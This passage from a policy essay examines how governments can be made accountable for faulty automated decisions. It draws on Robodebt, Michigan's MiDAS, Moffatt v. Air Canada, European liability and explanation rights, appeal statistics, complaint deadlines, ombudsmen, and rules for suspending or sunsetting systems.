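The Labor government agreed to that settlement after the Liberals had lost power. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland's announcement, *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, blamed the "heartless and disastrous policies of the former Liberal government". Paying therefore did Labor little political harm and may have helped it, as Levinson's argument would predict. The settlement could still worry future ministers, who now know that their opponents may one day announce compensation for harm their policies caused.

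Politics also helped determine the size of the payment. After winning office, Labor set up the Royal Commission, which published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. These documents supported a new claim of *misfeasance in public office* concerning five senior officials. To prove misfeasance, a claimant has to show that an official acted unlawfully and knew of, or was reckless about, both the unlawfulness and the likely harm. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the five officials had committed misfeasance. The Commonwealth pays the whole sum. The judge thought that if the claimants had proved misfeasance, it would have been easy to hold the Commonwealth liable for its officials' conduct.

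Robodebt still doesn't show that the risk of having to pay compensation has no effect on government. The class action began on 19 November 2019, the day the government stopped raising debts from averaging alone, so ministers may have been worried about a large claim as well as the embarrassment of losing in court. If other departments have dropped doubtful schemes because of the legal risk, there may be no public record of it.

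Victims will have waited a long time for compensation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, they will receive fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, of A$1,000 or A$1,750 depending on whether the government took money it had no right to keep. Those who want an individual assessment will wait until about mid-2028. Only about 125,000 people registered, equal to fewer than a third of those with unlawful debts. The 2021 settlement did not require registration, and one objector warned that the poorest victims were the least likely to realise that this one did.

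### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan had a similar scandal at about the same time. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency started using a system called MiDAS, which could find claimants guilty of fraud without anyone checking, even just for failing to return a questionnaire. The penalty could be four times the supposed overpayment, so a person who had received US$10,000 in benefits could be billed US$50,000 plus interest. The agency later reviewed more than 22,000 of these findings and concluded that 93% were wrong (Gielczyk 2019, *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account*).

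Grant Bauserman received a demand for US$19,910 in December 2014 and protested in time. The agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September it admitted that he had done nothing wrong, and it returned the money. He and others sued for damages. The state argued that people who had other legal remedies could not claim damages for a breach of the state constitution.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven judges sided with the claimants. They held that people can claim damages from the state when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement of that right to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists. They also held the state liable for its agents' actions, whether or not the agents were following an official policy. The dissenting judges objected that the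 majority had abandoned an earlier, more demanding test, and two of them argued that only the legislature could create such a right to damages.

The ruling matters because governments traditionally could not be sued without their consent, a rule known as *state immunity* or sovereign immunity. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* notes that this immunity is no defence in Michigan to a claim that the state broke its constitution. Federal law was moving the other way. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) explains that, in the same year as the ruling, the United States Supreme Court nearly ended damages claims that are based directly on the federal constitution and not authorised by Congress.

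Michigan settled for US$20 million three months after the ruling. The agency had first estimated that about 40,000 people were affected, but only 8,205 were eligible and 3,206 of them claimed, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). Most of the rest were ineligible because they had missed the deadline to sue, which was six months after they first lost money. The court therefore limited the class to people whose first loss came on or after 9 March 2015, well over a year after MiDAS began making fraud findings. After fees, about US$13.2 million remained, or roughly US$4,100 for each person who claimed.

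Those 3,206 people are about 8% of the 40,000, too few to justify the cost of the audit in the worked example. Many victims outside the class had received refunds, but a refund alone gives the state no reason to be careful, because it only returns what the state should never have taken.

Paying the money also put little pressure on the agency, because the legislature had set aside funds specially. Meanwhile, penalties and interest, including those on false findings, went into an account the state could spend from. Its balance rose from US$35.1 million in September 2013 to US$159.5 million three years later. Nobody knows how much of the increase came from people wrongly accused, because employers and people who really had been overpaid also paid into the account.

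As the account grew, legislators changed the law to allow more uses for the money and began spending it on job training. This slightly complicates Levinson's argument. Politicians paid attention to money they could spend on something popular, so a financial penalty might influence them if it visibly took such money away. It also suggests keeping penalty income out of the budget of any government that automates fraud findings.

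The compensation did not stop the false findings. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, a month before Bauserman's class action began and seven years before anyone knew whether the state could owe damages. But the case seems to have helped later. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) quotes the agency's director, Julia Dale, as saying that the case had "pointed out the limitations" of the computer system. The agency had already decided to replace the system for US$78 million (Bridge Michigan, 2024), nearly four times the settlement.

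### What the law offers a wrongly refused claimant

Companies have tried to avoid liability by arguing that software acted on its own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot told a bereaved passenger, Jake Moffatt, that the airline would accept a claim for a reduced fare after travel. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

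The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but they would find its reasoning hard to reject, since a company is already responsible for a wrong statement on its website. The sum is far too small to influence an airline, and very few passengers would spend months on a claim of that size, so the effect on Air Canada probably came from the embarrassing headlines.

California has put a similar principle into a statute. Under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The law doesn't create a new right to sue, which limits its value against government, because public bodies in California are generally liable only where another statute makes them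 liable.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed going further, with an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. Under the directive, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Member states did not agree on it, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

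The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if this is likely but too technically complex for the claimant to prove.

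The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not compensate a person whose benefit stopped because of faulty software. A claimant diagnosed with depression after a false debt might have a case against the supplier if the court accepted that the software was defective. The withdrawn directive would have come closer to helping most claimants because it was not limited to particular kinds of loss.

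### Missing technical evidence

A claimant who must prove fault needs evidence of what went wrong, and the body that owes the explanation may not have it. Jankov and Piernot (2026) describe automated decisions in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* as chains of models, data, services and business rules that different organisations often control. Buyers commonly log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model's version, its settings or the documents it retrieved. If the supplier has since updated or replaced the model, a test in autumn may not reproduce a refusal from the spring.

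This weakens the pressure in two ways. The claimant can't show that the department was careless, and a department that pays can't show that the supplier should reimburse it. A law could reverse the burden of proof by presuming fault when records are missing, which would give departments a reason to keep them. Good records would cost much less than the £10 million fault in the worked example.

Keeping records isn't enough if nobody outside government can get them. The documents that the Robodebt claimants lacked in 2021 concerned a simple rule that any lawyer could understand. Claimants will find it harder still to know what to ask for when a machine-learning model made the decision.

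### Insurers and suppliers as payers

Insurance could add pressure before any harm occurs. Suppose the faulty rule has a 20% chance of leading to a class action costing £10 million. The expected loss is £2 million, so an insurer has good reason to require the £1 million audit before it offers cover, or to charge much more without one. An insurer that covers many agencies also learns which checks prevent claims, which is harder for a single department that may see only one serious failure in a decade.

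American police agencies offer some evidence for this. Schwartz's *How Governments Pay* found that smaller agencies that paid nothing towards lawsuits from their own budgets could still face closure if an insurer raised the premium or ended the cover after large payouts. Insurers can therefore put pressure on small towns in a way that courts seldom do.

The same threat doesn't work on larger governments, because they usually insure themselves, as Schwartz explains in an article for the LPE Project, a network of scholars of law and political economy. They could create similar pressure by charging each department a premium based on its record. Australia's federal government already charges its agencies premiums through an internal insurance fund, Comcover. But a premium has no effect if the treasury raises the department's budget to cover it. And a department that pays the same premium whether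 or not it audits has less reason to audit than one with no insurance.

Making the supplier liable can work even when few victims sue, as long as its customers' software has the same fault. Suppose 20 departments buy the same faulty program, and each faces only £200,000 in successful claims. None of them would spend £1 million on an audit. But a supplier liable for all the claims would owe £4 million, and one £1 million audit would protect every customer. The supplier would also include the remaining risk in its price, so carelessly made software would cost more to buy.

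Making the supplier pay works poorly if the department chose the rule and the supplier wrote exactly the code it was asked for. The pressure then falls on engineers who had no say in whether holiday pay counts as wages, and the supplier would probably respond by asking the department for an indemnity. It would be more sensible to divide the payment according to who could have prevented the fault, although that again requires technical evidence. A small supplier may also go bankrupt, which leaves the victims unpaid unless they can turn to the department.

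Michigan's claimants sued the companies that helped build MiDAS. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to dismiss the claims against two of the companies for lack of jurisdiction. Those claims were still pending in June 2023, almost eight years after the agency switched off the automatic findings.

### Defensive departments

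Too much liability can also do harm. Serkin (2006) argues that American local governments are risk averse, so the prospect of a large judgment for regulating private property may deter them from acting even when they should. Serkin proposes reducing the compensation they owe. A similarly risk-averse benefits office might avoid a program that makes fewer mistakes than its clerks, because a single error in the program could lead to a class action, while the clerks' scattered errors rarely would.

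The agency might also have staff re-check every file, which would make people wait longer. If it has to compensate people for wrong refusals but loses nothing when it overpays, it may approve claims it should refuse. But where fear of headlines about fraud already makes officials inclined to refuse claims, liability for wrong refusals could make their decisions more balanced.

Liability may make public bodies secretive. Admitting a fault to one claimant can give evidence to thousands of others, so a department's lawyers will often advise it to settle quietly and admit nothing. The department behind Robodebt responded similarly to the first lawsuit over the scheme. Fear of personal ruin is a weaker objection to liability, because Schwartz's figures show that officers almost never pay. American courts have nonetheless justified qualified immunity partly by the worry that officials who might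 have to pay would become timid.

Governments could reduce this temptation by making departments owe less for errors they disclose early. For example, a department that found its own error, told everyone affected and repaid them within a few months might owe only their actual losses, while one that hid the error would owe several times as much. In the worked example, though, a department that expected to pay only £200,000 by staying silent would still prefer that to repaying £10 million, unless it thought a whistleblower, an auditor or a journalist would probably expose the error.

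## Requiring an answer to every complaint

A claimant whose holiday pay the program counted as wages may only want someone to look at her payslip, not to sue. When clerks made these decisions, she could ring every day until one of them reopened her file, but repeated calls have no effect on a program.

A *duty to respond* requires the department to answer every complaint, even when silence would embarrass nobody. In the simple model of an official's choice, this mainly raises *k*, the chance that a fault becomes known, because somebody has to open the file. It can also help with attribution if the answer names someone who could have changed the result. It does little to raise *s*, the size of the loss, unless people who answer late or badly face consequences.

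### What a useful answer requires

A full version of the duty has six parts:

1. **Notice:** the refusal letter says that software made the decision.
2. **Reasons:** the letter gives the facts and the rule behind the refusal.
3. **A deadline:** the department must reply to a complaint within a set time.
4. **A human answerer:** the person who replies can override the program.
5. **Escalation:** an unresolved complaint goes to someone outside the department.
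6. **Correction of similar cases:** the department finds everyone else with the same problem.

Unless she is told that an automated system made the decision, the claimant will probably assume that an official read her payslip and knew the rules. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) says in its drafting guidance that it is good practice to require agencies to tell each person when a decision was automated. Yet when the country's information regulator checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, only four disclosed that they did so, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

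From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy policies must describe automated decisions that significantly affect people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that this may cover ordinary software and cases in which a person makes the final decision. That is wider than most European rules. But few claimants read a privacy policy, and those who do won't learn from it how the department decided their own case.

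Reasons are more useful when they are specific. "We counted £600 of holiday pay as wages for the week of 4 May" lets the claimant see the mistake, while "your income was too high" does not. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a distinction between formal compliance, where an explanation exists, and substantive compliance, where the person can act on it. Canada's directive on automated decisions allows formal compliance for low-impact systems, for which the government need only explain common results on a page of frequently asked questions. For systems with more impact, it must explain each refusal.

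Reasons also give a court something to examine. In *Barre* (2022), a Canadian official had revoked two people's refugee status after comparing their photographs with those of Kenyan students. The two objected that the government had probably used facial-recognition software, which is unreliable for Black women. The Federal Court overturned the decision, mostly because the official had not adequately explained the refusal to investigate their objection.

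Britain shows why a deadline matters. Since 2013 most benefit claimants have had to ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider a decision before they can appeal to a tribunal, and the law sets no time limit for the department to respond. Social security appeals fell from about 507,000 in 2012–13 to about 112,000 two years later. The department was also carrying out fewer disability assessments, so the new step explains only part of the fall. But a claimant who has waited months for the department to reconsider may well give up before appealing.

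An internal reviewer also needs to be free to disagree with the original decision. In 2017 the same department revealed, in reply to a freedom-of-information request, that it had a target of upholding 80% of original decisions. Such a target gives reviewers a career reason to leave errors uncorrected. The department later dropped the target.

Sometimes the reviewer has no power to overrule the software. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026) describes reviews in Australian aged care that may take up to 90 days, in which the reviewer can only reassess the person and enter the answers into the same tool. This corrects the result if the assessor recorded somebody's mobility wrongly, but not if the tool gives mobility too little weight.

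Escalation works best when the complainant doesn't have to start again. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of American public health insurance for older people, patients can appeal when an insurer refuses to cover treatment. If the insurer stands by its refusal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer itself, so the patient doesn't need to know that the reviewer exists.

An outside reviewer also needs a decision to review. In *Pintarich* (2018), most judges in an Australian federal appeal held that a computer-generated letter from the tax office was not a "decision", because nobody had gone through a mental process of reaching a conclusion. Laws that treat the computer's result as a named official's decision avoid this problem.

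### Rights against automated decisions in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 22, an organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, the person has explicitly consented or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. The organisation normally has a month to respond, with up to two more for complicated requests.

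Benefit decisions usually depend on a law that authorises them. That law must contain "suitable measures" to safeguard people's rights, which is a vaguer protection. *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, a 2023 post by the legal scholar Paul Daly on Administrative Law Matters, points out that many different safeguards could qualify. Whether a refused claimant can insist on a human reviewer therefore depends largely on where she lives.

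The word "solely" in Article 22 creates another gap, because an organisation can have a person sign whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in *SCHUFA* (2023). A German credit agency had scored a woman, and a bank then refused her a loan. The agency argued that it only produced a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a risk score that benefit officers nearly always follow could count as an automated decision.

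National courts have also looked at what the human reviewers did. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a dispute between Uber and drivers it had shut out of its app for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not satisfied that their role was much more than symbolic.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but just giving her a formula would not. If the credit agency claimed that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh its interest against hers.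 Before this ruling, scholars including Daly had doubted that the GDPR gave people any free-standing right to an explanation.

Britain's replacement for Article 22 gives people the right to obtain human intervention, get information about the decision, make representations and contest the result, as Huq sets out. A department can still avoid these duties by giving an official a meaningful part in the decision, and British courts don't have to follow *SCHUFA* in asking how heavily the official relied on the software.

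Article 86 of the EU's AI Act avoids this problem by covering decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output. The text of *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. But the article itself sets no deadline and gives no one the power to change the result. It probably wouldn't cover the holiday-pay program, since the Act isn't meant for software that only carries out rules written by people.

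It is hard to say when Article 86 starts to apply. An Austrian government manual, the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gave the date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems but left Article 86 alone, so formally the right has applied since August. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the rules classifying systems as high-risk start only on 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A department could therefore argue that it owes no explanation for an existing benefits system until 2030.

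The postponed rules include the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case. Until that duty takes effect, some people will have a right to an explanation under the Act without having been told that such a system was used.

### The Australian bill

Kate Chaney's private member's bill of September 2026 would create the legal framework for automated decisions that the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended. The government had accepted that recommendation but not carried it out. According to Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would make agencies disclose where they use automation, let a human override high-risk decisions, and give people a right to a fast review.

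The policy paper behind the bill proposes a plain-English explanation for every affected person, with a technical one on request. For high-risk decisions, it also proposes a rapid review inside the agency and then an external reviewer who can make the decision again by hand. Unlike the government's AI policy, the paper also covers software that follows fixed rules.

Organisations for older people and people with disabilities supported these ideas. Patricia Sparrow, head of the Council on the Ageing, asked for "a real person with authority to review and change" a decision, as The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported. Chaney also surveyed 761 constituents, and nearly 85% wanted a right to review. People who answer an MP's survey on automation are unlikely to be typical voters, so the exact figure is not a reliable measure of public opinion.

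The paper recommends that agencies act on the problems people report, but no number of successful complaints would oblige an agency to reopen similar cases. The bill may never pass, because the government has its own plans. In July it asked the attorney-general to lead work on a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026) has also made its drafting guidance firmer, and now says that new provisions on automated decisions are expected to include transparency requirements and safeguards.

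### How few people appeal

Rights to review correct only the errors that somebody challenges, and some of the best figures on how often people do so come from American health insurance. Doctors often need the insurer's approval before providing care to Medicare Advantage patients. According to the health research organisation KFF, insurers made nearly 53 million of these decisions in 2024 and fully or partly refused about 4.1 million requests. Patients and doctors appealed about 11.5% of the refusals. Insurers fully or partly reversed about 81% of the appealed refusals, or only about 9% of all refusals.

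Appeals are rarer still in the private plans sold on the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov. KFF found that people appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023, and insurers upheld 56% of the refusals that were appealed. Most of these disputes are about bills for care the patient has already had, so there is less urgency and less help from doctors. Many people also don't know they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, about six in ten insured adults did not know they had a legal right to an outside appeal.

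People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and an appeal often supplies documents that were missing the first time. The 81% success rate on appeal therefore doesn't show that 81% of all Medicare Advantage refusals, which would be more than 3 million, were wrong. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth makes a similar inference when it alleges that an algorithm called nH Predict has a 90% error rate, on the grounds that patients win about nine in ten appeals. (The company says that the tool does not make coverage decisions.)

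A random sample gives a much lower figure than 3 million. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general reported on 250 refusals by large Medicare Advantage insurers in one week of June 2019. About 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If the same share applied in 2024, more than 500,000 refusals would have been wrong.

None of these figures separates decisions by software from decisions by staff. British benefit appeals show a similar pattern. Tribunals find for the claimant in roughly two-thirds of hearings about the Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit for working-age adults. A high success rate on appeal is a good reason to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

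### Using a few appeals to correct thousands of decisions

Suppose a benefits program makes 100,000 decisions and gets 10,000 of them wrong. If 1% of the people it wronged appeal and 80% of them win, the appeals correct 80 errors and leave 9,920. Ten times as many appeals, with the same success rate, would still leave 9,200 errors.

The law would do much more if it made the department review every case decided in the same way once a set number of appeals on the same point had succeeded. Each column of the table shows how many errors the department corrects if three faulty rules cause most errors, people appeal at the same rate whatever the fault, and a review finds everyone affected.

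| Cause of the error | Wrong decisions | No forced review | Review after 30 wins | Review after 10 wins | Review after 5 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday pay counted as wages | 6,000 | 48 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Partner's income counted twice | 3,000 | 24 | 24 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Claim starts on the wrong date | 900 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 900 |
| Unrelated data errors | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
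| **Total** | **10,000** | **80** | **6,032** | **9,008** | **9,901** |

With a threshold of ten, the same 80 successful appeals lead to more than 9,000 corrections. This is practical because the department can search the program's log for the affected files.

The threshold also changes how much the department would gain from an audit. If each error cost a claimant £1,000 and the department had to repay it, the department would pay £80,000 without a forced review and just over £9 million with one. With a forced review, a £1 million audit that prevented the errors would save the department far more than it cost.

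A department could try to stay below the threshold. It might settle each case before a ruling, as Australia's did during Robodebt, or record ten appeals about holiday pay under ten different headings. Settled and withdrawn cases should therefore count, and someone outside the department should decide which appeals raise the same point. Some claimants may fear that a review will uncover an old overpayment, so the law could bar the department from using the review to collect debts.

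British law does almost the opposite. Under section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998, when a tribunal or court rules that the department has misunderstood the law, other claimants with the same problem can generally benefit only from the date of the ruling. The department keeps what it wrongly withheld from them before then. This protects the public budget, but it also means the department saves more money the longer a ruling is delayed.

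Still, British officials have corrected past cases in bulk. The department found that it had underpaid people it moved from older sickness benefits to a newer one. By June 2021 it had reviewed about 600,000 cases and paid arrears of about £613 million to 118,000 people. So a search of this size is feasible even in an old and complicated benefit system.

### India's fines for late answers

A duty to respond needs a penalty for ignoring it, and many Indian states fine the official responsible. Madhya Pradesh passed the first right-to-public-services law in 2010. The law lists services such as income certificates and water connections, names the official post responsible for each, and sets a deadline. An applicant who gets no answer can appeal twice. The second appeal authority can fine an officer 250 rupees for each day of delay, up to 5,000 rupees, and can give the money to the applicant.

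A small experiment in Delhi tested similar incentives. India's Right to Information Act requires a named officer to answer a request within 30 days or risk a personal fine. Peisakhin and Pinto (2010), in *Is Transparency an Effective Anti-Corruption Strategy?*, had slum residents apply for ration cards. Some applied and waited, some also filed an information request about their application, some paid a bribe, and others had a letter of support from a local organisation. The information request worked almost as well as the bribe, while waiting and the letter did much worse.

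The request only asked an identifiable official what had happened to the ration card application. The result shows that answering one person's question can speed up that person's application, but those who filed requests may have jumped ahead of people who waited.

Bihar went further in 2015 with a law covering many kinds of complaint. A grievance officer hears the citizen and the responsible department together and must decide within 60 working days. In an experiment described in *Something to Complain About*, the economists Chinmaya Kumar and M. R. Sharan helped elected ward representatives use this system to complain about stalled local works. The works became more likely to go ahead, including in wards represented by people from the Scheduled Castes, who have little influence over more powerful village leaders. The formal hearing seems to have given these representatives some leverage.

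These laws penalise delay, but an automated benefits system could refuse 10,000 people overnight and meet every target for speed. The fine would have to apply to late human replies to complaints, and even then an officer could avoid it with a quick "no" as easily as with a quick correction. A better rule would also penalise officers whose replies an outside reviewer repeatedly overturns. The original law in Madhya Pradesh is also weak because it imposes a fine only if the applicant appeals, and few do.

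### Deadlines and publication in American finance

American consumer-finance complaints show that a deadline alone can get companies to reply. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, forwards complaints to the company concerned, which generally has 15 days to respond and up to 60 to give a final answer. Nearly all companies reply in time. Since 2012 the bureau has also published complaints in a database that shows how each company responded.

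A prompt reply can still be useless. In January 2022 the bureau reviewed complaints about the three big credit-reporting agencies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. In 2021 the agencies reported giving relief in fewer than 2% of these complaints, down from nearly 25% in 2019. The bureau criticised their heavy use of template replies. The agencies suspected that credit-repair firms had sent many of the complaints in bulk, but a person with a real error in their credit file could receive the same template.

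Publishing complaints seems to put a different kind of pressure on companies, by driving customers away. *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection* (Dou and Roh, 2024) found that after mortgage complaints became public, applications fell more at banks with more complaints. The drop was larger where borrowers had other lenders to choose from. Benefit claimants can't choose another department, so a public list of complaints would put less pressure on a department than on a bank. It could still help journalists and members of parliament see that hundreds of people have the same problem.

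Empty replies also discourage future complaints. *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation* (Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, 2017) examined FixMyStreet, a British website for reporting potholes and broken lights to the local council. People whose first report led to a repair were 57% more likely to send another. A department that answers every complaint with the same paragraph may therefore see complaints fall and wrongly conclude that its program has improved.

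Even a well-run system may help some people more than others. Haendler and Heimer (2021), in *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance*, found that people from poorer areas who complained to the bureau were about 30% less likely to get money back. Requiring the department to review similar cases reduces this inequality, because a retired accountant's successful appeal about holiday pay also corrects the decision for a warehouse worker who never complained. This doesn't help when an error affects only people who seldom complain, such as claimants who can't read the letter, so the department will find those errors only by checking a sample of decisions itself.

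### Complaints and replies written by machines

Language models have made it much easier to complain. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that models had helped to write about 18% of the text in American consumer-finance complaints by late 2024. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, says that models have drastically increased the workload of many Australian courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

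A claimant who struggles with official forms can now produce a clear letter in a minute, which partly answers the objection about unequal access. But this could also generate more complaints than officials can handle. Suppose appeals against the benefits program rise from 1,000 a year to 11,000 and each takes an hour to review. The department would then need about six full-time reviewers, up from less than one. If it hires nobody, it will miss the deadline for replies or its reviewers will stop reading the appeals.

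Chaney's paper acknowledges that a large number of reviews could be a burden and suggests that some low-risk decisions may not need a right of review. That is reasonable for a library late fee. For a benefit that pays someone's rent, charging for appeals or requiring a strict form would deter the poorest claimants along with the frivolous ones. Grouping similar appeals is more promising. If 5,000 of the 11,000 concern holiday pay, the department can settle that question once and then correct every affected case.

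A department may also want to use AI to answer the letters. In its 2025 drafting guidance, Australia's parliamentary counsel tells agencies to consider not automating the review of other decisions. That seems wise where the reviewing software relies on the same rule or data as the original decision, because it will tend to confirm the original mistake. A different model might catch some errors, but the claimant would still have no named person accountable for the result.

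The quality of machine-written replies may also depend on who is asking. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* examines disparities in how models justify decisions to different demographic groups, and warns that unequal explanations could comply with the wording of the EU's rules without serving their purpose. Clerks' explanations vary too, but a model's tendencies would affect every letter the department sends, so the department should compare the model's replies to different groups before using it.

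AI is probably most useful for sorting complaints. It can group those that describe the same fault in different words and alert the responsible officer when a group starts to grow. It can also draft replies, as long as the person who signs them has time to read the file and the power to change the decision.

### Ombudsmen who can only recommend

When the department's own answer doesn't resolve a complaint, an ombudsman offers a free and fairly informal alternative to court. Most ombudsmen who deal with government can recommend a remedy but can't order one. Even so, English councils carry out about 99% of their ombudsman's recommendations, which are usually for an apology, a modest payment or a change in procedure.

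Recommendations fail more often when many people have the same complaint, because the cost rises with the number of people affected. In March 2024 Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman recommended payments of £1,000 to £2,950 for women whom the Department for Work and Pensions had told too late about a rise in their state pension age. The ombudsman doubted the department would comply and asked parliament to step in. That December the government apologised for the late letters but refused to pay, saying compensation could cost up to £10.5 billion.

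A faulty program also affects many people, so ombudsmen are likely to be weakest on these faults. The Australian health department's response on the aged-care override fits this pattern.

One remedy is to make ombudsmen's decisions binding. Banks and insurers in Britain must already obey the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision if the customer accepts it. Extending this to government is harder to justify, because an unelected official could commit billions of pounds that parliament had meant for something else. A compromise would make orders binding for the individual complainant and let a minister decide whether to correct the same error for everyone else affected. The minister would have a fixed time to accept the wider correction or give parliament written reasons for refusing. Since *Bradley* (2008), a case about lost occupational pensions, English courts have required ministers to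 have good reasons for rejecting an ombudsman's findings.

Courts can give orders, but they mostly decide one case at a time. As Administrative Law Matters notes, a pupil who challenged England's 2020 exam grades would at best have won a declaration about their own result, because cancelling the grade would not have produced a better one. Judges also see mainly the information the official had, which may include nothing about how the software worked. An ombudsman can investigate the whole system, but the Robodebt inquiry showed that this depends on officials telling the truth.

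## Suspending or replacing the system, and pressing its supplier

An official who receives an ombudsman's recommendation may prefer to leave the faulty program running. Some rules remove that choice by setting in advance when a program must stop. These rules select which programs stay in use, so they can work even though the threat of punishment has no effect on a program.

| Device | Who triggers it | On what evidence | How to evade it |
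|---|---|---|---|
| Permission that lapses | Nobody, because the date is fixed | The department's case for renewal | Renew out of habit, or call the program a new one |
| Suspension above a set error rate | An auditor | A random sample of decisions | Define "error" narrowly |
| Independent testing | A tester, before launch and during use | Past cases with known correct answers | Pick a friendly tester, or hide the results |
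| Public register | Journalists, campaigners or members of parliament who read it | The department's own description | Leave the program out, or play down its role |
| Contract rights to inspect and leave | The department | The supplier's code, logs and test results | The supplier claims trade secrecy, or the department never uses the rights |

### Permission that runs out

A program normally runs until somebody stops it, but if its legal authority lapses after, say, two years, it stops unless somebody signs a renewal. *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper by Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, proposes such "sunset clauses" for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. It also proposes tying each permission to a stated use, so a department that bought a program to read payslips would have to apply again before using it to look for fraud.

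A renewal also shows who kept the program going and when. But if the department has let its clerks go by then, the minister has to choose between renewing a poor program and making no payments. The decision should therefore be due well before the permission ends, while there is still time to hire staff or buy a replacement.

### Choosing the error rate

Suppose a law suspends a benefits program when an audit finds errors in at least 4% of the decisions it checks. The result depends partly on luck because the auditor sees only a sample. The table shows how often the rule would suspend a sound program, which errs in 2% of cases, and how often it would fail to suspend a bad one, which errs in 6%.

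| Decisions checked | Errors that trigger suspension | Chance of suspending the sound program | Chance of missing the bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 26% | 19% |
| 400 | 16 | 0.8% | 3% |

The larger sample is better, and one reviewer could check it in a week. But if the auditor repeated it every week, about a third of sound programs would fail at least once in a year through bad luck. Requiring a second sample before suspension mostly solves this, because a sound program would almost never fail twice in a row, while the bad one would do so about 94% of the time.

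An average can also hide a serious fault. If 5% of claimants have holiday pay and the program gets 30% of their cases wrong, this adds only 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. The auditor needs to sample groups like this separately and check decisions against the law. An auditor who used the department's manual, which counts holiday pay as wages, would miss these errors.

### The American deadline of April 2026

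The US federal government has tried compulsory removal on a large scale, though no set error rate triggers it. In April 2025 the president's budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before launch, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, and human review and appeal for the people affected. They had to stop any high-impact use that fell short.

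The memorandum exempts pilots of limited scale and duration. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing, but has to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid. The memorandum does not cover programs that only follow rules written by people, so it would not have stopped a US program like Robodebt.

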